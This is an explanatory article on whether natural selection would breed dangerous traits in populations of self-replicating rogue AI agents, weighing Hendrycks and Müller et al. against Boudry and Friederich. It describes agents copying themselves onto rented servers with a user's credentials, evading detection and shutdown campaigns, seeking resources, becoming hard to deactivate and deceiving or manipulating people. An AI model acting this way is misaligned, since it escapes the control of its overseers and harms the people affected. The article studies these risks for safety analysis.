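# Natural selection in populations of self-replicating rogue AI agents

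## What natural selection requires, and what a rogue AI population would be

Natural selection changes the make-up of a population when some members leave more surviving offspring than others and the offspring take after their parents. Biologists developed the theory for organisms, but it does not depend on cells or genes, and several researchers now ask whether it would apply to AI agents that copy themselves without permission. An AI agent is usually a large language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, sending messages and renting servers. A rogue agent is one that operates outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to direct it. A population of rogue agents would be many such agents running at once on rented, free or stolen computers. It would gain members when agents made working copies of themselves, and lose them when somebody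 shut agents down or the money for their servers ran out. Nobody has publicly documented a self-sustaining population of this kind, so claims about how one would change over time rest on theory, most of it borrowed from biology.

A population evolves when its mix of varieties changes, as when a variety that once made up one agent in a hundred comes to make up half. This can happen even while the total stays flat or falls. Copying alone doesn't change the mix. If a thousand identical agents become a million identical agents, the population has grown but not evolved. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), part of an exchange with the philosopher Maarten Boudry, makes the same distinction. It cites tests in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in the host machine, and adds that this "is not yet a consequence of evolution". Müller and his colleagues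 worry that self-copying makes evolution possible.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The standard short statement of what natural selection requires is more than fifty years old. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three principles, which in plain terms run:

- Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
- Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
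- Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

While all three conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin pointed out that they don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits could pass through genes, cytoplasm or culture. He also noted that they don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Selection could therefore begin in a rogue population before it ran short of computers.

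Godfrey-Smith (2007) refined the earlier wording in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointing out that the trait must be heritable but fitness need not be. If tall parents have more children than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects anyone's fertility. Heredity also requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble a randomly chosen member of the population, so copying need not meet any fixed standard of accuracy.

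A hosting company that deletes the most conspicuous rogue agents changes the makeup of the population, but evolution follows only if the survivors then copy themselves and the copies are inconspicuous too. Godfrey-Smith considers a similar case, in which disease kills one type faster than another while nobody reproduces. He concludes that such culling is part of natural selection but not sufficient on its own.

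### What the conditions mean for an AI agent

Copies of an agent could differ in several parts. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. The scaffold's text includes the prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, and the memory, which holds notes the agent writes as it works. OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that became popular in early 2026, keeps this text in ordinary files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes one file that the agent reads at the start of every session, which sets out the agent's personality, values and style of communication.

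Variation would arise easily. One copy might run on a different model from its parent, another might have an edited instruction, and a third might have spent a week on a task that filled its memory with notes no other agent has. According to *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018), the textbook summary, *variation, differential reproduction and inheritance*, is valid only where differences arise mainly during reproduction. But agents also change while they run, as in the last example. The Bau Lab's agents install tools, fix bugs they meet and write down what they learn, and a copy could inherit all of these changes. Some changes would be blind variation, which arises regardless of whether it helps, and others would be directed variation, which an agent or a person introduces because they expect it to help. Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to require variation to be random. Selection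 can work on directed variation, though it then explains less of the outcome.

An agent's fitness is the expected number of surviving copies it contributes to the next generation, whatever goal it pursues. An agent that copies itself because of a bug in a backup script is as fit as one that copies itself on purpose, if both are expected to leave the same number of surviving copies. Fitness would depend on traits such as whether an agent pays its hosting bill, how quickly it can set up a new server, and how much attention it draws. Many other traits, perhaps including the tone of an agent's emails, would not affect fitness.

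A trait can give an advantage in one environment and none in another. Lewontin describes an experiment in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA strands copy themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, ordinary strands doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Similarly, an agent's ability to evade a particular filter would give it no advantage until somebody installed that filter, and a large advantage afterward.

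Heredity is less simple for a working agent than for a file, which a computer can duplicate exactly. A copy that starts with a blank memory loses whatever its parent had learned, and a copy that has to switch to a cheaper model may respond quite differently to the same instructions. If every agent in the population calls one company's model over the internet, they all share the same weights, and selection can act only on the text and software in which they differ. Resemblance can also come from a shared environment, and Godfrey-Smith quotes a version of the conditions by John Endler that requires the resemblance between parent and offspring to be at least partly independent of it. For example, an agent and its copies might all survive because they are hosted by a careless company. They resemble one another in survival, but they have passed on nothing that would help a copy elsewhere.

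### The unit of selection

Lewontin's main purpose in 1970 was to show how widely the three principles apply. Any entity that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences can evolve, and he considered molecules, parts of cells, whole cells, organisms and populations. Among rogue agents, the entities that might evolve this way are a file of weights, a whole agent, a prompt and a lineage, meaning an agent and all the copies and modified copies descended from it.

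A replicator is the thing whose structure passes into copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines an interactor as the entity that meets the environment as a cohesive whole, so that replication becomes unequal. In an animal, the genes are the replicators and the body is the interactor. In an AI agent, files would be the replicators and the running agent would be the interactor. The running agent gets caught or pays its bills, and the files survive or disappear with it.

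Which files count as the replicator depends on which ones are copied together. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on OpenClaw-like agents, estimates that the text that makes one such agent distinctive takes up about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up roughly a terabyte. In its simplest example, which is harmless, a user asks her agent to duplicate itself. While she sleeps, the agent rents a virtual server with her credentials, downloads the public OpenClaw code, copies its personality files across and starts the new instance. Both agents send their queries to a model hosted by a company, so no weights are copied. In a population that spread this way, the replicator would be a small bundle of text, and a mutation would be an edit to it. Agents that stole and ran their own weights would pass on a much larger bundle, and each copy would cost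 much more.

Selection can also favor a trait at one level and oppose it at another. Lewontin describes a mutant strain of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles inside the cell multiply faster than the normal ones, although a fungus that contains only abnormal particles dies. Similarly, a snippet of text could get copied into more and more of an agent's memory while making the agent less likely to survive.

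In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry doubts that today's systems contain much that could count as a unit of selection. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's observation that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that a single "system" may consist of dozens of models called up briefly for separate tasks. If nothing persists, there is no individual to count. This is a fair description of much commercial AI, and it weakens any claim that such products already compete to survive. The argument is weaker for an agent with its own files, memory and server, which is the kind that could go rogue and stay that way.

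An agent's lineage matters as well as its immediate success, because one agent might produce many copies that all fail within a month while a slower one produces a few that keep going. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, therefore judges a program by the long-run growth of its descendants as well as by its own reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators ask of any agentic system, "Can this system become a lineage?" The system would need autonomous copying, persistent prompts, memories, tools or code, ways of modifying them, some pressure that rewards one version over another, and access to the outside world. A system with all of these has a working evolutionary loop, even if its model is not very capable.

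### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Lewontin's conditions do not specify who or what determines which variants reproduce. *Evolvable AI*, the paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that began the exchange with Boudry, divides the possibilities into two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide which AI systems to copy, while in an ecosystem scenario, survival in an open environment determines which ones reproduce.

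Earlier research on digital evolution made a similar distinction. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes evolutionary algorithms as centrally controlled, with parents selected in synchronised rounds, which makes them a form of artificial selection. Self-replicating programs evolve without such rounds. Programs that don't meet the conditions for survival cease to exist, and those that last longer tend to copy themselves more often.

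Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* classes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, as breeding. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the result on programming problems. Boudry calls this breeding because people chose the tests, and scores on them largely determine which agents become parents. His example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a sealed digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time without anyone picking the winners.

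Boudry grants that both arrangements meet Lewontin's minimal conditions, and Godfrey-Smith holds that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. The same mathematics applies to both scenarios, but copying depends on usefulness to a customer in one and on persistence in the other, so different traits spread.

People can breed rogue agents, so being rogue does not by itself put an agent in the ecosystem scenario. For example, a criminal might steal an agent, run fifty versions of it and keep copying whichever brings in the most money. The versions are rogue because he has no right to direct them, but he is still breeding them. Müller and his co-authors answer, in a passage that Boudry quotes, that once copying takes few resources and many different people do the selecting, the result looks more like ecology than breeding. A real rogue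 population would probably be a mixture, with criminals favouring some agents, companies removing others and the rest surviving only if they can keep a server running.

### How selection changes a population

The Price equation, named after George Price, gives the exact change in any measurable trait from one generation to the next. Let *z* be an agent's value for the trait, for instance the number of messages it sends in a day, and let *Z* be the population's average. Let *w* be the agent's fitness and *W* the average fitness. Finally, let *z′* be the average value of the trait among the agent's copies. Then

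ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E[w (z′ − z)] / W

where Δ means "change in", Cov is the covariance and E is the average over the whole population. The part with the covariance is the selection term. It is positive when agents with a high value of the trait tend to leave more copies, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the trait has no bearing on copying. The other part is the transmission term. It measures how far copies differ on average from the agents that made them, and it gives more weight to the agents that leave the most copies. In words, the average changes because some agents multiply more than others, and because copies are not quite like their originals.

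Fisher's fundamental theorem, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930, covers the case without mutation. Harris derives it by taking fitness itself as the trait and setting the transmission term to zero, which leaves

ΔW = Var(w) / W

Variance in fitness is never negative, so average fitness can only rise or stay level, and it rises faster the more the agents differ in fitness. This holds only while each variant's fitness stays fixed. If defenders learn to spot the most common variant, average fitness can fall even while selection continues. Mutation can also lower average fitness. In organisms, mutations are usually harmful, and selection and mutation reach a balance. An agent that redesigns its copies could make the transmission term strongly positive or strongly negative.

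Suppose a population has two variants that both copy themselves perfectly. The ordinary variant multiplies by 1.10 each generation and the new one by 1.15, and the new one starts as 1% of the population. The ratio of new to ordinary agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.15/1.10, or about 1.045, each generation. The selection coefficient (*s*), the relative advantage in growth per generation, is therefore about 0.045. The new variant makes up half the population once the ratio has grown 99-fold, which takes ln 99 / ln(1.15/1.10), or about 103, generations.

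| Share of the new variant | Generations | If a generation lasts a day | If a generation lasts a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 54 | 8 weeks | 1 year |
| 50% | 103 | 3.4 months | 2 years |
| 90% | 153 | 5 months | 2.9 years |
| 99% | 207 | 6.8 months | 4 years |

More than half of the time the new variant takes to reach 50% of the population passes before it reaches 10%, so someone who sampled a few dozen agents early on could easily miss it. By Fisher's theorem, average fitness rises slowly when the variants are at 1% and 99% because there is little variance in fitness. It rises about 25 times faster when they are equally common. Halving *s* roughly doubles every figure in the table.

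At these growth rates, 10,000 agents would become about 360 million after 103 generations, but they would probably run out of machines long before then. The shortage would not change the timetable if it reduced both variants by the same proportion, because the calculation depends only on the ratio between them. Chance is a more serious problem. A variant that begins as a single copy with a small advantage may well die out before it spreads, and the example skips that stage by starting the variant at 1% of the population.

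Imperfect copying can cancel the advantage. If one in twenty of the new variant's copies came out as the ordinary kind, the variant would multiply by only 1.15 × 0.95, or 1.0925, per generation. That is less than the ordinary kind's 1.10, so the variant's share of the population would shrink.

Differences in generation time, the time from an agent's start to its making a working copy, can also drive selection. Godfrey-Smith shows that this can happen even when every individual leaves exactly two offspring. In his example, one type splits after one day and the other after two, so they grow by factors of 2 and about 1.41 a day. Starting from 1% of the population, the faster type would make up half of it in about 13 days. Software might copy itself within minutes or wait months for an opportunity, so differences in generation time could easily outweigh differences in the number of copies.

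The literature offers three views of what would follow. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect selection that escapes human control to produce dangerous agents. Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, answer that people still breed AI and that this is far from selection in the wild, though they agree that AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. The third view is that capable agents would design their successors, so blind selection would have little effect. The disagreement depends on what copies inherit, whether lineages decay, which goals and behaviours selection favours, and whether agents would adapt faster than defenders respond.

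## The case that uncontrolled copying would breed dangerous AI

Most of the argument that selection would make AI dangerous comes from two works. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) is mainly about companies and armies choosing among competing AI systems. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry more about systems that come to reproduce in the open without anyone's permission, which is closer to the case of rogue agents. Both works rely on evolutionary theory and comparisons with living things, and *Evolvable AI* also uses results from digital evolution.

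### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens safety measures. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents of the future will tend to be selfish, even if many developers try to build agents that aren't.

Selfish behaviour, as Hendrycks uses the term, spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, and requires no bad intent. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for every cub would become rarer, although no lion understands why. Hendrycks also says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits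 as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans, and gives the example of an AI that helps people build AIs that are more intelligent but harder to interpret. These definitions are broad enough to include an honest product that sells well. Evidence that selection favours selfish AI in this sense would therefore not show that it favours AI that lies to people or attacks them.

Hendrycks then applies Lewontin's three conditions. Variation is the easiest to meet. He expects many useful agents rather than one all-powerful system, with owners adapting them to different jobs. Some owners will also set looser rules than others. In one of his stories, less responsible companies replace the instruction not to break the law with an instruction not to get caught breaking it.

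His second condition, retention, is weaker than heredity. It requires only that each generation resemble the last to some degree, which can happen without reproduction when a developer modifies an old model, agents imitate earlier agents, or engineers reuse a dataset or an architecture. If every company drew equally on everybody's previous models, the new models would all resemble the old ones, but none would resemble its own predecessor more than it resembled a rival's. Retention would hold, but heredity as Godfrey-Smith defines it would not, so one model's advantage would not build up in its successors. An agent that copies its own files does pass its traits to its own successors, so in this respect the theory fits rogue agents better than it fits the AI industry.

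The remaining condition is that some variants spread faster than others. Accuracy and low cost would help an AI spread, and so would merely appearing useful, for instance by telling users what they want to hear. Hendrycks argues that owners are more likely to shut down an AI that is simple to deactivate than one so entangled in daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. He also expects power-seeking to spread, because an agent with more influence and resources does its owner's work better. Weak constraints help too, because an agent willing to break the law can do everything a law-abiding one can, and more. Breaking the law is an advantage only while the agent goes undetected or the fines are smaller than the profits. A company whose agent gets caught may have to withdraw every copy.

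Hendrycks uses the history of AI to argue that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was stronger and more general but harder to understand. Large language models then developed abilities that their makers had not predicted. At each step, developers gave up some transparency for better performance. Losing transparency does reduce safety, but it isn't evidence that the systems became more selfish.

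Another of Hendrycks's examples counts against his argument. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, which gave the browser some of the entrenchment he fears in AI, but people stopped using it once it had a reputation for being slow and unreliable.

Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is certain. He accepts that evolution sometimes produces altruism, but argues that AI development offers poor conditions for it. He also acknowledges that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection.

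### Markets compared with self-copying agents

In most of this argument, people do the copying, as when a company imitates a rival's design or a customer adopts a product. Hendrycks says much less about agents that copy themselves. He lists the ability to copy themselves onto other computers among the harmful features that could give agents an edge. He also points out that an AI could copy itself perfectly and without limit, while people need nine months to produce a child and around 20 years to raise it. He expects AIs to modify their own code, perhaps thousands of times an hour, and the least constrained systems to drift furthest from what their programmers intended.

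The argument that selection favors dangerous traits is more direct for rogue agents than for agents competing in a market. In a market, an agent has to satisfy or deceive a customer. A rogue agent has no customer unless it sells something, and it spreads if it finds computers, keeps them and avoids the people who want to shut it down. Self-preservation and gathering resources would therefore add directly to its fitness, whereas in a market they help only as far as customers tolerate them.

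However, Hendrycks's argument relies heavily on rivalry between companies, which matters less once an agent has escaped. Rivalry could explain why companies build agents that can escape and why they guard them badly, but it doesn't explain what happens to the agents' descendants.

Perfect copying also creates a difficulty, because selection requires differences between copies. Hendrycks attributes these differences largely to directed variation, in which agents edit themselves or design new ones. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry examine in more detail how this might work.

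### What makes an AI evolvable

Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI as systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". The technical requirement is a set of parts that somebody can copy, vary and compare, which many AI systems already have. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, The Brighter Side of News' account of the paper, mentions Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which improve prompts through repeated variation and selection. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. Researchers have used similar methods to search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. These all belong to the breeder scenario, since the researchers decided what counted as success.

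The ecological condition is an open environment, as in the ecosystem scenario. The paper argues that open-weight models could provide one, because anyone can download, modify and pass on their weights, and no single breeder controls how they spread. This is its reply to Boudry and Friederich, who object that designers still lead the process.

Proponents of this view draw their evidence that open selection breeds selfish behaviour mostly from digital evolution. In Tierra, a sealed world of self-copying programs, parasites evolved that lacked their own copying code and used that of nearby programs. The hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. Cooperative programs also arose, and cheats invaded their populations.

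Avida, another platform, gives each program its own protected memory. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* explains that a program reproduces by copying its instructions one at a time, and that a copying error replaces the correct instruction with a random one. Avida also rewards programs for logic tasks. When researchers let hosts and parasites evolve together, the conflict repeatedly produced more complex functions.

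These experiments show that parasitism can arise from random errors in programs that have no intelligence. But the experimenters provided the computers, the electricity and a first program that could copy itself. A rogue agent would have to obtain computers and a means of copying itself, despite opposition.

### Danger without general intelligence

Müller and his colleagues think evolvable AI could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. Boudry, their main critic, agrees in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the debate has focused too narrowly on that threshold. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the group's favourite example, the rabies virus, which has no mind yet changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. People also have weak points, such as an appetite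 for sugar and a desire for affection and attention. The Brighter Side of News reports the group's view that current language models can already exploit the desire for affection. To manipulate people, an AI may therefore need only a trait that happens to work on them.

Self-replicating AI could also harm people without manipulating them. When cyanobacteria evolved photosynthesis, they changed the atmosphere and made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms. AI systems and people also share resources, and the authors conclude that an efficient self-replicator "will sooner or later divert resources that are vital to our survival". This follows only if the population keeps growing. Shutdowns or the price of servers might stop its growth while it is still only a nuisance.

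The authors' stronger argument, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that allow escape, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. A made-up example shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a million rogue agents are running, and 100 of them carry a change that makes them harder to detect. A shutdown campaign removes 99% of the ordinary agents but only half of the changed ones, leaving about 10,000 ordinary agents and 50 changed ones. The survivors all multiply at the same rate until there are a million again, and the campaign repeats. The changed agents make up 0.5% of the population after one round, 20% after two and 93% after three.

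Imperfect control is much riskier against a large and varied population than against a small one. The same campaign against a thousand agents would probably have met no changed agents, and would have left about ten survivors to track down.

Müller and his colleagues also doubt that careful breeding would be safe. Farmers have bred animals for milk, meat and calm temperaments, which don't help the animals outwit people. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive them. The developers would also have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and Müller and his colleagues point out that behavioural tests are poor at revealing rare catastrophic failures. For example, a failure that occurs once in a million uses has about a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests. In their view, the breeder scenario could lead to the ecosystem scenario if a system learned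 to deceive people and used that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation.

### Acquired improvements and borrowed code

An agent's copies could inherit its saved notes, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built up at work. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. An agent might also pass on an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, or a merge, which combines the weights of several models. Useful lessons inherited this way would make the transmission term in the Price equation positive, so the average agent could improve from one generation to the next even if no agent left more copies than any other.

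Agents might also adopt ready-made functions. As the technology site Stuff describes the idea, a language model could predict what function it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that provides it. For instance, an agent whose lineage kept losing servers over unpaid bills might install a public payments library. The authors compare this to bacteria, which can acquire resistance genes from other lineages, and to cancers, which can switch on developmental programs already in the patient's genome. In each case the lineage gains a complex ability in one step rather than through a long series of lucky mutations.

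The plug-and-play claim is a prediction, but a plausible one, because agents such as the Bau Lab's already install tools as they work. It doesn't follow that a lineage would keep the useful additions and drop the harmful ones. The claim also depends on agents being able to tell what they lack. The better they are at this, the more their development resembles engineering, which supports the rival view that capable agents would design their successors.

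### A new major transition

The paper's largest claim concerns major transitions in evolution, an idea that Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith made famous in a 1995 book. These transitions are rare events that reorganise life, as when single cells first formed bodies. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes transitions that only change how information is stored and passed on from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection.

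The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and his co-authors see early signs in AI of new forms of heredity, through adapters and merges, and of teams of agents working as units. But they say AI has not crossed two thresholds, because people still maintain the systems and deployment policy still limits open-ended evolution.

Past evolutionary transitions give no reason to expect another on any timetable. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought that these transitions could easily not have happened and that there might be no more. The warning about rogue agents doesn't depend on another transition, since bacteria that evolve resistance are still bacteria and still kill people.

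### The demand for complete control

If imperfect control selects for escape, the remedy is perfect control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the authors' main recommendation is that people control AI reproduction centrally, and that this control be "absolute and complete". The Brighter Side of News reports that their more specific proposals include human approval before a system deploys or hosts itself, checks on where adapters and merges came from, and routine tests that penalize deception.

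Müller and colleagues defend early action with the precautionary principle, which the Rio Declaration of 1992 applied to threats of serious or irreversible damage. They argue that since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, governments should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This is a reason to act under uncertainty, but it doesn't make the evolution of rogue agents more likely. Complete control over copying would also be hard, because anyone who has already downloaded an open-weight model can copy it without asking.

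Karl Ulrich of the University of Pennsylvania imagines how such evolution might begin in ordinary commerce. His 2026 article in the journal *AI and Ethics* uses the term digital proto-life for software that replicates, varies and differs in fitness, and follows it through three invented scenarios:

- **Lamarck:** coding agents that modify themselves.
- **Remora:** companion chatbots that seek resources. A remora is a fish that attaches itself to larger animals.
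- **Mycelium:** trading bots that operate through a DAO-LLC, a blockchain-run organisation with the legal form of a company.

In these stories, software gains computing budgets, emotional bonds with users and legal leverage without reaching general intelligence. They illustrate how selection could work through customers and contracts as well as hacking, but they are not evidence that it will. Ulrich's proposal that regulators limit replication rates is useful for judging the whole argument. The limits would be modelled on R0, the number of new infections that one case of a disease causes in a population with no immunity. For rogue agents, the equivalent would be the number of surviving copies that an average agent leaves.

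### Premises that need evidence

The case for dangerous evolution among rogue agents depends on each agent producing, on average, at least one new copy without help from people. A successful copy in a test does not show that a population would last. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and his colleagues judged in their April paper that no known agent was capable of full self-replication. By July they were writing that current systems had already replicated themselves without explicit prompting. The two statements are compatible if full self-replication includes finding and keeping machines to run on.

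If agents left too few surviving copies to replace themselves, the population could die out before an advantageous variant became common. With an average of 0.9 surviving copies per agent, a population of 1,000 would fall to about one agent in 66 generations. A variant with the advantage used in the earlier worked example would need 103 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half.

The case also requires copies to inherit differences that affect their survival. Digital organisms clearly do, but their whole genome is a short program, whereas an AI agent consists of a large model and a much smaller body of text and software. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes early direct experiments in which language models wrote self-replicating genomes and also served as the parent. For agents in the wild, researchers would have to show that one agent's descendants consistently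 survive better than another's, and that they do so because of what they inherited rather than because they share an environment.

Finally, small advantages need enough generations to add up. Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. Over 80 years, that would mean a new generation about every 42 minutes for a million, or every two and a half seconds for a billion. A program can edit a file that quickly without producing a new generation. Selection acts only when a difference changes how many copies survive, and many of the differences that matter to a rogue agent would take longer to have that effect. If a hosting company bills monthly and closes unpaid accounts, selection for paying the bill can act only about once a month, however often the agents rewrite themselves.

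## The case that AI evolution is closer to breeding than to wild selection

In *The Selfish Machine* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but argue that little follows from this about what kind of AI will result. They argue that selection comes in degrees, and that the more that agents with foresight direct it, the less it resembles the process that made animals selfish. They draw on the philosophy of biology and the history of breeding and risky technologies, and report no experiments on AI.

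Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which covers breeding as well as selection in the wild, to show that AI undergoes natural selection. He then predicts that AI will be selfish based on how selection works in the wild. Hendrycks deliberately sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection, but Boudry and Friederich think it matters a great deal for predicting which traits spread.

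### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich describe these degrees of selection using the idea of a Darwinian space, which they borrow from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. It is an imaginary graph in which each axis measures one property of an evolving population. Textbook cases of natural selection sit near one corner, and marginal cases sit further away. Computer viruses are marginal because people write them and they often don't mutate, although the most infectious ones do spread furthest. Empires are marginal because the successful ones grow without producing small offspring.

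Boudry and Friederich discuss these parameters:

- Fidelity of copying, which is high but not perfect in textbook cases.
- Smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning how gradually fitness changes as traits change. If one small edit usually ruins a program, its lineage can't improve by small steps.
- Reproductive specialisation. An animal's eggs and sperm are separate from the rest of its body, while an agent's working notes can go straight into its copies.
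- Dependence on intrinsic features. In textbook cases, individuals succeed because of their own characteristics rather than luck.
- Direction of transmission. Traits can pass from parent to offspring, which is vertical transmission, or between individuals that are not parent and copy, which is horizontal transfer.
- Size of the usual change. Wild animals mostly change through small variations, whereas engineers can replace a whole design at once.
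- Directedness. Variation can be blind or directed, and so can the selection of which variants reproduce.

They consider directedness the most important factor, and directed selection more important than directed variation, because a breeder who waits for random mutations still decides what those mutations lead to.

The table compares four populations on the parameters that best distinguish them. Boudry and Friederich discuss dogs, cats and commercial models. The entries for rogue agents are inferences from how such agents would copy themselves.

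| | Pedigree dogs | Feral cats | Commercial AI models | Rogue agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of variation | Mutation, and breeders' choice of mates | Mutation, and the cats' own choice of mates | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers | Copying errors, saved notes and deliberate edits |
| Transmission | Vertical | Vertical | Vertical, with much borrowing between companies | Vertical, with borrowed text and code |
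| Usual size of change | Small | Small | Often large | From one edited line to a different model |
| What determines which reproduce | Breeders | Food, disease, rivals and mates | Companies, customers and regulators | Money, servers and defenders, and sometimes criminals |

Rogue agents resemble commercial models in how they vary and feral cats in how they are selected.

Borrowing between companies weakens heredity in commercial AI, so natural selection "loses traction", as Boudry and Friederich put it. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* makes a similar point about companies themselves. Much of a company's character comes from its executives, who can't be copied when it creates a subsidiary. The effects of selection can accumulate only as long as descendants still resemble their ancestors. If each generation kept half of what made its parent distinctive, about 6% would remain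 after four generations.

But borrowing doesn't make a population harmless, because bacteria exchange genes and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. A population's distance from the textbook case is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Most of the reassurance in Boudry and Friederich's argument comes from their claims about who controls reproduction.

### Control over reproduction

According to *The Selfish Machine*, biologists most commonly define a domesticated population as one in which people control which animals breed. Animals that escape and choose their own mates have gone feral. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most roam unsupervised.

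Whoever controls reproduction can decide which traits spread. Owners kill dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed from them, so friendlier dogs have more offspring. This selection has been ruthless, but it has mostly produced meek animals. Boudry and Friederich expect the same of AI as long as people decide which systems to develop and release. In his popular account of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry notes that when a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife, the company hurries to remove the behaviour.

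Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to be aggressive, and an army could select the AI systems that kill most efficiently. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the resulting traits depend on what the breeder wants, and hardly any breeder wants an animal that attacks its owner.

Breeding can also leave wild instincts in place. Boudry points out that after thousands of years dogs still bite and cattle still struggle at slaughter, because breeders started with wild animals and only partly changed their instincts. AI systems have no wild ancestors, but language models learn from text written by people, who evolved by natural selection. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, calls this the mimicry channel. Models learn to imitate people who want to stay alive and gain power, and the right context can trigger those patterns. Drexler thinks they are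 easier to modify than an animal's basic drives.

Biologists disagree about how to define domestication, which the comparison relies on. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) reject the common view that domestic species are those under human control, and say that no existing definition reliably separates domestic from nondomestic populations. This makes the history of dogs a less clear precedent. The central point still holds, because a company that decides which models to copy can select against aggression whatever biologists call the process.

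Hendrycks answers that competition will push companies into breeding dangerous systems whatever they intend. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made flying safer. Airlines competed on their safety records, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that operators would sacrifice safety to build cheap reactors.

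They concede two differences. AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators can't concentrate on a few known ways for it to fail, and even its makers don't fully understand how it works. Before genetics, farmers faced something like this second problem, and attempts to breed new potatoes often produced poisonous ones. The airline comparison has another weakness. Passengers pay for safety because they are on the plane, whereas much of the harm from an escaped agent would fall on people who never bought it. Customers therefore have less reason to reward a company for preventing escapes, so the incentive has to come from regulation and liability law.

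### Whether a deployed model has a stake in being copied

Boudry also claims that a deployed language model gains nothing from deceiving people. *What Does AI Want?* defines deception in biology as sending false information that benefits the sender's survival or reproduction. A moth with deceptive wing markings does not know it is deceiving anything, but the genes for the markings spread because predators are fooled. Boudry calls this a feedback loop and argues that a deployed model has none, because whether it deceives a user has no effect on how many copies of it will exist.

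Drexler reaches a similar conclusion by looking at training. In an animal population, selection acts on whole organisms, which either reproduce or don't. AI developers instead select parameters, architectures and training procedures, keeping the ones that reduce errors, learn efficiently or reliably lead to useful systems. None of these criteria rewards a system for continuing to exist. Training also uses a half-trained model's poor answers to improve it, whereas an animal that dies young contributes nothing further. *The Resource Frame*, Drexler's January 2026 revision of the essay, adds that machines can do without much that organisms need. An organism must maintain itself and act to survive, but a stored model can sit unused for a year and then run again.

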